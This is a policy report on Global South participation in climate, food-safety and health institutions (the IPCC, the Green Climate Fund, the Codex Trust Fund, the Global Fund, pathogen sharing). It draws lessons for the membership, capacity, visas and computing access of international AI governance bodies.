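Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of Southern countries, about 8 percentage points more than the share who work in those countries. Of the 59 authors working in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Saudi Arabia has the opposite pattern, with 13 authors by workplace but only five by citizenship.

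A country can nominate authors who live elsewhere, which further complicates the count. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, lives and works in Paris. French officials warned her that competition for their nominations would be tough, so she applied successfully through Algeria (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*). The IPCC lists her country as France and her citizenship as Algerian.

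Even when contributors are counted by where they work, the South's representation has grown greatly, though from a very low base. Across all IPCC reports since 1990, people working in the South account for 31 percent of contributions, while the South has 84 percent of the world's population (Tandon 2025, *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*).

*Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) tried to explain the shortage of authors from developing countries. It counted 4,394 authorships in the panel's first four assessments and grouped them by country. More than 75 percent belonged to Europeans and North Americans, and 45 percent of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author. It then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others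 constant, to relate a country's number of authorships to its characteristics.

Income per person, population, university education and the use of English all affected how many IPCC authors a country had. English-speaking developing countries had 2.5 times as many authors as other developing countries. The small islands of Oceania were the most under-represented. African countries had more authors than their wealth and population would predict, while Asian and South American countries had fewer. This suggests that the supply of scientists was a large part of the problem, and that the IPCC's selectors were not simply overlooking Africa. The bureau can select more people from countries with few scientists, but changing its election rules can't increase the number of scientists there.

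The second study, *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera and colleagues, 2016), used CVs and publications to trace where contributors to the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions had trained and whom they wrote with. American and British institutions had trained more of them than institutions in any other country, including many authors who formally represented other countries. A small group regularly wrote papers together. According to Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?*, 85 percent of the 20 authors with the most such ties had worked on at least one earlier assessment, and half had worked on three or more.

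Corbera and colleagues conclude that wider geographic participation may bring in fewer new viewpoints than people assume. This is a fair warning against judging diversity of views by nationality alone, but the study measured authors' training and co-authorship, not their views. A Brazilian energy economist with a London doctorate may still know things about Brazilian farming or electricity that a British colleague does not. Economists and engineers also dominated the volume, so adding more of them from the South would do little to widen its range of disciplines.

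Southern authors also have a harder time once they are on a team. In a survey for the IPCC's task group on gender, which 533 contributors answered, only 65 percent agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Tandon's interviewees mention English, journal subscriptions that their universities cannot afford, and colleagues who dominate discussions. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts, distinguished better numbers from "actually having agency once you're in the room".

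### Comments and line-by-line approval

Governments approve the short summaries that most officials read. They first send written comments on a draft, then meet the authors and approve the text line by line, by consensus. The authors check that each change still matches the underlying chapters. Even a state with no authors can therefore object to a sentence and hold up the text until it gets an explanation or new wording.

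Governments use this right unevenly. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines the 4,954 written comments on the draft summary of the sixth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. The United States sent 540, France 393 and Britain 381, while Saudi Arabia sent 202 and India 172. Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and Saint Lucia also commented actively, despite their tiny civil services.

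Authors incorporated 31 percent of the comments that Crippa and Bayer could analyze. A government's comments were more likely to be incorporated when more of the academics responsible for a passage worked in its country. The chance was roughly 20 percentage points higher if about a third of them did than if none did. The comparison allows for differences between countries and between passages, so better comments from rich governments don't fully explain the result.

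The reason for the pattern is less certain. Crippa and Bayer suspect that academics benefit from pleasing the government that funds research in their country. But when they showed IPCC authors made-up comments attributed to different governments, the authors did not favor their own government's. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, Saint Lucia had a high success rate with few or no authors of its own, so a well-chosen comment from a small state can succeed.

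### Blocs at the UN climate talks

Governments never agreed on a voting rule for the UN climate talks, so they take almost all important decisions by consensus. In practice, consensus means that the chair hears no sustained objection. A chair can overrule one small country, as the chair at Cancún did with Bolivia in 2010, but is unlikely to try this with a large group.

Most developing countries belong to several negotiating groups. The Group of 77 and China covers nearly all of them, and it contains smaller blocs, including the African Group, the Least Developed Countries, and the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has 39 members. A bloc lets a delegation of three people follow many parallel meetings, because members divide up the topics and one negotiator speaks for the whole bloc on each. Over the years, some of these negotiators have become as expert as any from the United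 States or the European Union.

Larger blocs find it harder to agree on specifics. The Group of 77 includes Saudi Arabia, which sells oil, and Pacific states that rising seas could make uninhabitable. Its members can usually agree on money from rich countries but often disagree on how fast the world should cut emissions.

### The Green Climate Fund's board

The Green Climate Fund, which governments agreed to create in 2010, has a board of 24 members, 12 from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. The developing countries' seats include one for small islands and one for the least developed countries. Each side provides a co-chair. At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on how much capital a country has paid in.

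The board tries to decide by consensus. For years it had no alternative, and in July 2018 a meeting broke up without approving any projects. A year later, members agreed on a rule for votes when consensus fails:

1. At least four-fifths of the members present and voting must support the decision.
2. The decision fails if four or more members from either side vote against it.

If all 24 members vote, a decision needs 20 votes, so any five opponents can block it. Four can also block it if they are all from developed countries or all from developing ones. Neither group can therefore spend money without substantial support from the other, but a single government can no longer stop a project on its own.

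Developing countries have equal votes on how the fund spends its money but very little say over how much it gets. Donors decide separately how much to pledge, and the United States cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges in 2025.

### How 1.5°C became a limit

The 1992 climate convention committed governments to avoid dangerous climate change but set no temperature limit. In 1996 the European Union adopted a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Over the next decade this became the usual definition of dangerous warming, although 2°C was already too much for low-lying islands.

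The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) began pressing for a 1.5°C limit on warming in 2008. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, its members and their allies campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". A few dozen leaders wrote an accord there in which they kept the 2°C goal but promised to consider 1.5°C in a later review. A year later in Cancún, governments formally adopted 2°C and scheduled the review for 2013 to 2015.

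The review gave the islands a scientific hearing they had not had before. Over two years, negotiators questioned more than 70 experts. The resulting May 2015 report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. Saudi Arabia and some others resisted drawing conclusions from it, so the review did not settle the matter by itself.

At the Paris climate talks in December 2015, the small island states found allies outside their bloc. A forum of 43 vulnerable countries, including Bangladesh and the Philippines, called for limiting warming to 1.5°C. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a "high ambition coalition" that the European Union and the United States joined. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

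Governments meeting in Paris also invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C, which was probably the islands' largest effect on science. The fifth assessment had found only a limited number of studies on how to stay below 1.5°C, because few researchers had treated it as a serious target. The invitation gave researchers a reason to do such studies and a deadline for finishing them.

The special report, which had 91 authors, came out in October 2018. It found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. It also estimated that limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would reduce sea-level rise by about 10 centimeters by 2100 and expose up to ten million fewer people to the associated risks. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN talks "welcome" the report, but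 by then governments, companies and campaigners were using 1.5°C as their benchmark.

IPCC seats explain very little of how small islands got the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. Hardly any IPCC authors came from small islands, and diplomats demanded the goal before the IPCC had examined it in detail. Membership of the UN talks was essential because it let the islands put the goal in a negotiating text, but they had been members since 1992, so membership alone was not enough. Negotiating as a bloc made their demand hard to ignore, and the need for consensus gave larger powers a reason to satisfy it. The wording also made the goal easier to accept, since "pursue efforts" does not commit any country to a particular emissions cut. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

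### The campaign for a loss-and-damage fund

"Loss and damage" means harm from climate change that people have not prevented or cannot adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. AOSIS asked for money to cover it before there was even a climate convention. Its campaign took more than 30 years:

- **1991:** Vanuatu, on behalf of AOSIS, proposes an international insurance pool for losses from sea-level rise. Rich countries would pay according to their income and emissions. The 1992 convention leaves the pool out.
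- **2007:** The phrase "loss and damage" enters a decision of the talks, in Bali.
- **2013:** Negotiators from the Group of 77 walk out of a late-night session in Warsaw. The conference creates a body to study the problem and coordinate help, but no fund.
- **2015:** The Paris Agreement gives loss and damage its own article. In return, the United States gets a statement that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.
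- **2021:** The Group of 77 asks for a funding facility in Glasgow. Rich countries offer a three-year dialogue.
- **2022:** Governments put funding on the formal agenda in Sharm el-Sheikh for the first time, and agree to create a fund two weeks later.
- **2023:** A committee of 14 members from developing countries and 10 from developed ones designs the fund. Governments approve the design on the first day of the Dubai conference.

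Southern governments had held the same seats throughout, so their seats cannot explain why countries agreed to the fund in 2022. Three things had changed. The whole Group of 77, not just the island states, now supported the demand. Pakistan, which chaired the Group that year, had suffered floods a few months earlier that affected 33 million people. The European Union dropped its opposition late in the conference, which left the United States isolated.

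The need for consensus slowed this campaign. Developing countries are about two-thirds of the parties and could have won a majority vote decades earlier. But a fund that the donors had voted against would probably have stayed empty, because developing countries could not have made anyone pay. By waiting, they got the donors' consent but little money. Early pledges came to about $700 million, while Pakistan's floods alone caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses.

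Developing countries won a larger share of the seats on the new fund's board (14 of 26) than on the Green Climate Fund's (half). They did so mainly through their bargaining power as a bloc, and the seats now give them a say in who gets the money. Most of them did not want the World Bank to host the fund, but it is doing so for an interim period.

### When consensus blocks the poorest

Consensus also protects Southern governments that disagree with the islands. The IPCC has spent nearly three years arguing over when to publish its seventh assessment. Small islands and the Least Developed Countries want all three main volumes ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, the 45 Least Developed Countries said any backtracking would politicize science "at the expense of vulnerable countries".

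China, India and Saudi Arabia have been among the governments that want more time for the reports, and they argue partly on grounds of inclusion. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* explains that a rushed schedule is hardest on governments with small teams, where the same experts may have to write and review the reports. The concern is reasonable, but several of the governments with the smallest teams have asked for the faster schedule.

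The IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable for its seventh assessment report (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Governments had narrowed seven options to four (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). At a resumed online session in December, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off the timetable (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Under the slowest of the four options, the volume on impacts and adaptation, which matters most to small islands, would appear in April 2029, after the stocktake has ended.

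## How health and food-safety bodies include poorer countries

AI bodies could copy several methods that food-safety and health bodies have tried for including poorer countries. For about two decades, a trust fund helped developing countries take part in writing food standards. Countries and communities that use grants from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria hold half the votes on its board. Indonesia took a more confrontational approach in 2007, withholding bird-flu samples until other governments agreed to discuss who would get the vaccines.

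### The Codex Trust Fund

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), writes international food standards. It works much like SC 42, except that governments now usually adopt the finished standards by consensus rather than by vote. World Trade Organization rules treat these standards as the benchmark for food safety, so a country that exports fish or spices has a strong interest in their wording.

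More than 120 low- and middle-income countries belonged to Codex in the early 2000s, but many could not afford to attend its meetings. FAO and WHO launched a trust fund in 2003 with a planned budget of $40 million, as Lewis reported for the news site SciDev.Net. According to FAO (2017), 15 member states and the European Commission contributed only $21 million in total.

Slorach, Kedera and colleagues, in *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, a review for FAO from about 2010, describe how a country got support:

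1. Its official Codex office applied, ranked the meetings it wanted to attend and named its delegates.
2. FAO and WHO sorted applicants into three groups by income. They aimed to spend 60 percent of the money on the poorest group, 30 percent on the next and 10 percent on the richest.
3. The fund paid for the delegates' travel and daily expenses.
4. Each delegate had to report back within a month. A country with missing reports could lose its support for the following year.
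5. The country paid a growing share of the costs itself and left the scheme after three to seven years.

These conditions made ministries choose priorities before a meeting and share what they learned afterward. They also favored countries that already had a competent Codex office, and the Codex offices in many developing countries had very little money or staff.

### What the travel money achieved

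Attendance rose after the fund began work in 2004, but a large gap remained. Slorach and colleagues report the share of members in each group that attended:

| Type of meeting | Industrialized members | Developing members |
|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–2003 | 60–70% | 17% |
| General committees, 2006–2008 | 60–70% | 25–27% |
| Separate working groups, 2008 | 30–45% | Under 10% |

The general committees deal with subjects that affect many foods, such as labeling and hygiene. Developing countries were least represented in the working groups, where a few members prepare a text before the full committee sees it. Slorach and colleagues conclude that these countries already mattered a great deal in "decision making" but much less in "decision shaping".

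Written comments also increased, from 106 submissions by 17 countries in 2003 to 212 by 29 countries in 2014, according to FAO. It does not specify whether the figures include rich members, and FAO and WHO were training Codex officials during the same years, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the fund. Some governments also doubted that comments were worth sending without a delegate to defend them. An FAO paper on Latin American participation likewise argues that a country can take part in decisions only by attending in person.

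The evidence on what happened when support ended is mixed. By the end of 2009, 23 countries had left the scheme, 16 of them in Latin America, and some of these then attended fewer meetings. Others found domestic funding, as in Uruguay, where the national technology laboratory and the meat institute paid for delegates. FAO later reported that attendance trends were positive even after countries left the scheme, and that Viet Nam's government now funded its own delegates. Countries with a large food export industry probably found it easiest to keep attending. Companies can also pay for delegates, though this puts the delegates' independence at risk. In 2008, Nestlé paid for Mali's delegates to attend Codex meetings.

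### From travel to national capacity

According to a report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, members disagreed from early on about whether the fund should pay for training and national committees or only for attendance. The fund mostly paid for travel, which cost about $4,600 per trip between 2004 and 2013. At that price, sending one expert from each of SC 42's roughly 25 developing-country members to two meetings a year would cost about $230,000.

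By 2010, Slorach and colleagues had found that the fund had widened attendance and made some progress in helping countries prepare national positions, but had done little to increase the scientific data they supplied. Codex sets limits on contaminants based partly on measurements of what is in food. If nearly all the measurements come from Europe and North America, an African delegate can object to a limit but will struggle to propose a better one. In its later years, the fund paid for a study of mold toxins in sorghum in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, which gave those countries data of their own.

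FAO and WHO started a second fund in January 2016. According to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*, the focus shifted from widening participation to building national capacity, and the fund needed $3.3 million a year for 12 years. Each country could receive up to $150,000 over at most three years, according to WHO's *How much funding can be applied for?* Neighboring countries could apply together, as El Salvador and Guatemala did.

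Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* reports that the second fund started 43 projects in 62 countries, and that these led to more proposals, national positions and data from poorer members. This is the organizers' own account, and such effects are harder to check than the number of trips funded.

The fund ran out of money before its 12 years were over. By September 2025, it could not start new projects and had paused several existing ones, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). In November, the Codex executive committee noted that the fund was being phased out and wanted members to consider other ways to help, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*. The nearest alternative is the Standards and Trade Development Facility, which pays for projects on food safety and plant and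 animal health. But FAO told its members in November that the facility could not replace a fund designed to strengthen national Codex institutions (STDF, 2026).

An AI fund could easily repeat this history. Travel grants show results within a year, while a national team that can produce its own test data takes much longer to build and needs money that donors may not renew. The second design suited the problem better but was more vulnerable to sudden cuts, because a laboratory project stopped halfway provides less than half the benefit of a finished one.

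### The Global Fund's board

Governments and private donors created the Global Fund in 2002 to pay for prevention and treatment, mostly in poorer countries. Its board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten:

- **Donors:** eight seats for governments that contribute, one for private foundations and one for companies.
- **Implementers:** seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organizations (one each from developed and developing countries), and one for communities living with the diseases.

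The Global Fund's board tries to decide by consensus. When it cannot, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the donor members present and two-thirds of the implementer members present. If everyone attends, that means seven votes from each group, so any four donors or any four implementers can block a decision. The Green Climate Fund's board divides power in a similar way, but the Global Fund gives votes to patients and campaigners as well as governments.

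Implementers have used their position to change policy, although decision-making by consensus makes the effect of their votes hard to isolate. In November 2004, the United States and some other donors wanted to delay the fifth round of grants. Developing countries and campaigners pressed for the round to go ahead at a board meeting in Arusha, Tanzania, and the board agreed. Implementers also needed the support of most of the donor group.

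The community and NGO members probably had a more distinctive influence. They pushed for the strategies on gender equality and sexual minorities that the board adopted in 2008 and 2009. Several governments in the implementer group punish homosexuality, so a board with only state seats would have been less likely to address sexual minorities.

Equal votes let recipients help decide how to share budget cuts, but have not given them control over the size of the budget. In November 2011, the board cancelled its eleventh round of grants because it expected too little money from donors. In 2025, the fund cut grants it had already awarded by about $1.4 billion, and that November's pledging conference raised $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion.

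Board members from poorer countries also have less help preparing for meetings. Two members represent almost all of sub-Saharan Africa, so each has to consult more than 20 governments, while a large donor can draw on a whole aid ministry. The political scientist Garrett Wallace Brown argued in 2010 that the board's equal structure had not removed the donors' advantages. African members later set up a joint office in Addis Ababa to analyze board papers and prepare common positions. The office supports them roughly as India's standards bureau supports Indian experts in SC 42.

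### Indonesia's virus samples

Recipients on the Global Fund's board bargain over money that belongs to others. In 2007, by contrast, Indonesia had samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus that rich countries needed. The virus had killed more people there than in any other country, and scientists elsewhere wanted the samples to track its changes and develop vaccines.

Under the system at the time, national laboratories sent flu samples to a few WHO-linked centers, mostly in rich countries. The centers turned suitable strains into starting material for vaccines and gave it to manufacturers. Nobody owed the country of origin anything in return. When Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped the country's shipments. She argued that Indonesia had sovereign rights over the virus and would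 probably be unable to buy the vaccine in a pandemic.

Many scientists and Western officials replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including its own people. This concern was reasonable because foreign laboratories could no longer check whether the virus was adapting to spread between humans. But Indonesia's refusal quickly put the issue on the agenda. In May 2007, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, called for new rules on sharing viruses and vaccines. Indonesia sent some samples during the negotiations but did not return to regular sharing.

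The talks took four years. The swine-flu pandemic of 2009 strengthened Indonesia's argument, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance. In 2011, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries promptly share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies give something back in two ways:

- Vaccine makers that receive the viruses sign contracts with WHO. They choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 percent of their vaccine output in a pandemic or reserving it at affordable prices.
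- Companies that use WHO's flu laboratory network together pay about $28 million a year, half the network's estimated running costs when the Assembly adopted the framework. Much of this goes to laboratories and preparedness in developing countries.

The contracts are the framework's main strength, because companies accept the obligation before an emergency, while they still have a reason to agree. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive on time. Governments could still ban exports, as several did with vaccines and medical supplies during COVID-19.

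### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The 2011 framework covers only flu, so no such deal was in place for COVID-19. South African scientists promptly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, and many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, where most people were still unvaccinated.

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement that extends the flu bargain to other pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that share. But governments left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

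The Assembly set May 2026 as the target for the annex, but in early 2026 negotiators were still divided over much of it. African and other developing countries wanted standard contracts binding every company that used the material. They also wanted benefits between pandemics, such as licenses to make vaccines locally. Several European governments worried that strict conditions would slow research and drive companies away.

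Southern governments have less leverage now than Indonesia had. Laboratories can often work from a pathogen's genetic sequence, which scientists post online within days, so a ministry that keeps the physical sample may be withholding very little. Those who want samples can also turn to a government that asks for less in return. From late 2025, the United States, which was leaving WHO, sought separate health aid deals with African governments that included terms for sharing samples. A country that needs money for HIV drugs will find it hard to hold out for a better global agreement.

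### What Southern states could withhold from AI developers

Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples worked because the virus was changing locally, the health ministry controlled the samples, and foreign governments feared the disease would reach them. Few things that AI companies or safety institutes want from the Global South meet all three conditions.

Language data looks like the closest parallel, but much of it is already outside any government's control. Developers can collect text from the web, hire speakers abroad or generate artificial examples. The Network found Telugu graders in Canada without asking India. Governments do control some valuable material, including public broadcasters' recordings, court records and school textbooks. But if a language has few wealthy speakers, a company may accept a worse product, which would mostly harm those speakers.

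Attaching conditions to data seems more promising than refusing to share it. Lawyers and data scientists at African universities have written the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere, who may have to share benefits. The license resembles the flu framework on a small scale. It will work only if enough owners of good data adopt it and someone can show when a company has broken its terms, which is difficult once the data has been used to train a model.

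Large countries have more power because of their markets. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children. They restored access after receiving promises of safeguards. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also pressing the company, so the blocks only partly explain those promises. Still, they showed that a government in the Global South can block a widely used system at short notice and get a response from its developer.

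Lesotho could not expect the same response, because few companies would notice the loss of its customers. Smaller states would have to act through a bloc such as ASEAN or the African Union, and each member would be tempted to keep the service while its neighbors held out. Blocking a product also hurts local businesses that rely on it, and does little against models that people can download. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers makes holding out somewhat easier. The threat is most believable in public procurement, where a ministry can delay a purchase without cutting off anyone's access.

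Safety institutes most need evidence from deployment. Developers have usage logs, but often cannot tell from them whether a farmer lost a crop after bad advice or a clinic missed an emergency. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices hold that information. A government could offer it to foreign evaluators in return for a say in what they test and a promise to publish the results. The government should agree on these terms before handing over the information, as with flu samples.

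Refusing outright to share evidence would give Southern countries less leverage here than it gave Indonesia over bird flu. Foreign institutes have so far managed without evidence from most of these countries, and their governments do not fear a faulty chatbot abroad as they feared bird flu. That could change if evidence from the South gave early warning of a danger to rich countries too, such as a new kind of automated fraud or an agent that evades its controls. Withholding it would then also endanger people in the country that found the problem, and officials there would have to decide whether better terms were worth the delay.

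## Barriers to participation and the remedies that match them

Like climate and health bodies before them, AI bodies have to deal with countries that have no seat and with countries that have one but lack the people or money to use it. Giving a country a seat in time to use it removes barriers to entry, such as a closed guest list, but not barriers of capacity, such as a shortage of specialists.

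The table compares six AI bodies. The shares for Southern countries are based on the Group of 77's list, except for SC 42's membership figure, which is the committee's own count of developing countries.

| Body | Entry rule | Southern seats | Southern leadership | Who pays | Language of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | No published procedure | 2 of 10 | Britain coordinates; Singapore led parts of the trials | Members' governments | English |
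| SC 42 | Open to ISO and IEC national bodies | About 33% | 2 of 15 convenors, 4 of 27 renewed editorships | National bodies and experts' employers | Mostly English |
| AI summits | Host's invitation | 47% of countries endorsing the New Delhi text | India hosted one of four | Host, and delegations for their own travel | Mainly English |
| UN Scientific Panel | Application, then General Assembly appointment | 48% | 1 of 2 co-chairs | UN and voluntary donors | English, with some translation |
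| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | About 69% of states entitled to attend | 1 of 2 co-chairs | UN, donors and delegations | UN languages in plenary |
| WAICO | Signing and ratifying the agreement | At least 65% | No posts announced | Not published | Not published |

Southern countries have the largest share of seats in WAICO and the Global Dialogue, which any government can join, and the smallest in the Network. Open membership does not ensure leadership roles, however, since SC 42 is open to every national standards body but has few Southern convenors. The UN bodies have a Southern co-chair because a rule requires one.

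### Barriers that a seat removes

The plainest barrier to entry is that the Network has no admission procedure or published criteria that a country such as India could try to meet. Individual researchers can also face barriers, even at an open meeting. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, nobody could attend the UN Dialogue in a personal capacity, and non-governmental participants needed accreditation. An independent researcher in Dakar, for example, had to find an organization to register through.

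A country invited late joins after others have settled the text, as eight governments did with WAICO. Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, reports that Rwanda co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on human capital, so at least one African government took part early. But only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles. Nalwoga suspects that the small number of African endorsements reflects poor consultation or a mismatch with African priorities, though some governments may not have got around to signing.

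Adan argues that excluding countries early can lock an agreement into a framing that later members reject. Her examples are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which faltered after major economies negotiated them largely among themselves. A seat solves this problem only if the country gets it before drafting starts.

Membership in an institute network gives only partial access to security-sensitive results. Kenya's institute helped analyze transcripts from the Network's cybersecurity tests, which an outsider could not have done. But governments may share their most sensitive findings only with a smaller group. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A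 new member could therefore learn little about the most dangerous capabilities.

### Visas and travel money

Switzerland hosts ISO, IEC, the ITU and the next AI summit, and it belongs to the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries with common short-stay visas. Schengen countries refused 14.8 percent of applications in both 2024 and 2025, according to VisasNews. Africanews' *Visa denied* (2025) gives 2024 refusal rates of 45 to 63 percent for applicants from Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, Nigeria and Ghana.

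These figures include tourists and people visiting relatives, so they probably overstate the risk for a diplomat on official business. Researchers have less protection. Citi Newsroom reported that Canada refused visas to more than 100 people who planned to attend the AI conference NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018, and to dozens more, mostly Africans, before the 2019 conference in Vancouver. Moguldom's *Canada Refuses Visas To More Than A Dozen African AI Researchers* reports that the organizers counted at least 30 initial refusals for 2019. At least one other AI conference moved its next event to a different country.

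Visa problems have persisted in the several years since those refusals. Participants at a 2024 symposium complained of waits of more than two years for American visa interviews in some countries, according to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025). In 2025, NeurIPS met in San Diego and Mexico City (NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025*). The Mexico City site gave researchers who could not enter the United States somewhere to present their work, but it was less useful for side meetings held in San Diego, such as the Network's.

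Even an unsuccessful application is expensive. *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (TimesLIVE, 2025) describes a 24-year-old who had left Sudan and was leading her group's preparations for the climate talks in Bonn. She spent hundreds of dollars and nearly two months on an application that officials rejected in under 48 hours.

Travel grants for researchers are also unreliable. Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field, ran workshops and gave travel grants for NeurIPS for eight years, then paused both in 2025 (Black in AI, *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program*, 2025). This matters to AI governance because conferences are where young researchers meet the people who later recommend them for panels and working groups.

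### Too many meetings

According to Globethics' *Civil Society Takes Its Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2026), Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and the UN's WSIS Forum on digital development in the week of July 6, 2026. Governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai the following week.

A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each forum, but the Central African Republic has only four diplomats at the UN in Geneva, who also have to cover human rights, health and much else. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, describes how such missions struggle to read all the documents, let alone answer them. Because each diplomat handles several subjects, few become specialists in any.

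South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of AI events has pushed many developing countries' priorities aside. New bodies keep appearing. Tech Policy Press' *Another commission for global AI governance* describes one of them, a commission on AI co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame.

Closing some of these forums would not necessarily help, because a country with no place in one may get a prominent role in another, as El Salvador did in the Global Dialogue. The burden of having so many forums falls mainly on states too small to choose well among them. Organizers could help more by avoiding scheduling clashes and accepting the same written submission at several meetings.

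### Working in English

Delegates who work in another language have less time to respond to a draft and often have to negotiate over wording they would not have chosen. Foloppe notes that draft resolutions at the UN often circulate untranslated and that the organization has cut its spending on languages. The disadvantage starts much earlier, since many university AI courses are available only in English, as Okolo and Raji point out.

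Egriselda López, co-chair of the Global Dialogue, said language barriers were also part of the reason that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups were missing from it, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). She thought the regional consultations had worked especially well for this reason.

English seems to matter in the technical bodies too. Among Southern countries, Kenya and Singapore are in the Network, and India and South Africa hold posts in SC 42. English is an official language in all four. China is the only exception, and it has far more AI specialists than any other Southern country. The numbers are small, and India and Singapore have other advantages, but English-speaking developing countries had a similar advantage in the IPCC's early reports. The pattern is weaker on the UN Scientific Panel, whose African members include people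 from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Senegal.

### Computing power and access to models

The United States had 67 percent of the world's identified AI data-center capacity in 2024, measured by electrical power, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Companies' published plans would raise its share to 73 percent by 2030. Capacity is also uneven within Africa. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that South Africa has 64 data centers and Egypt 13, and that blackouts are a daily problem in much of West and Central Africa.

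But testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For a speech recognition study, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of advanced chip time, which would cost less than $100 at typical rental prices. The SAfriSenti team, which built a South African benchmark, used university computers and cheap cloud services and had no outside funding. An outside study of fetal ultrasound in five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, yet none of its African contributors designed the evaluation or did the analysis.

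Continued access to computing time was harder to get than initial access. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support. Uhura tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with free credits from OpenAI. A company can withdraw such credits, and evaluators may hesitate to publish results unfavorable to it. None of the five benchmarking projects reported access to a model before its release or to the internals of a commercial model. Their results could therefore influence later versions but not the decision to release the models they tested.

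Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (deciding what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data and model access). None of the African projects with design authority alone achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

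Their analysis of the Network's joint trials shows that four ordinary members contributed substantially to the design of the agent trial, and that Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run any models. Canada does not appear to have run models in any of the trials either, so national income is not the whole explanation. The reports don't show whether Kenya wanted to run its own tests. Lack of money was a weak reason not to run them in the multilingual trial, at least, since both models were open-weight and anyone could rent the computers needed.

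Advanced evaluations need more resources. Testing an agent on long tasks can require thousands of runs, and looking for hidden behavior may require access to a model's internal workings. A Kenyan institute with a large computing budget would still depend on the developer for that access.

### Researchers who leave

Emigration reduces the number of people a country can nominate. Okolo and Raji's 42 percent figure covers top researchers worldwide, but poorer countries find it hardest to replace those who leave, because companies in rich countries offer higher pay and better equipment.

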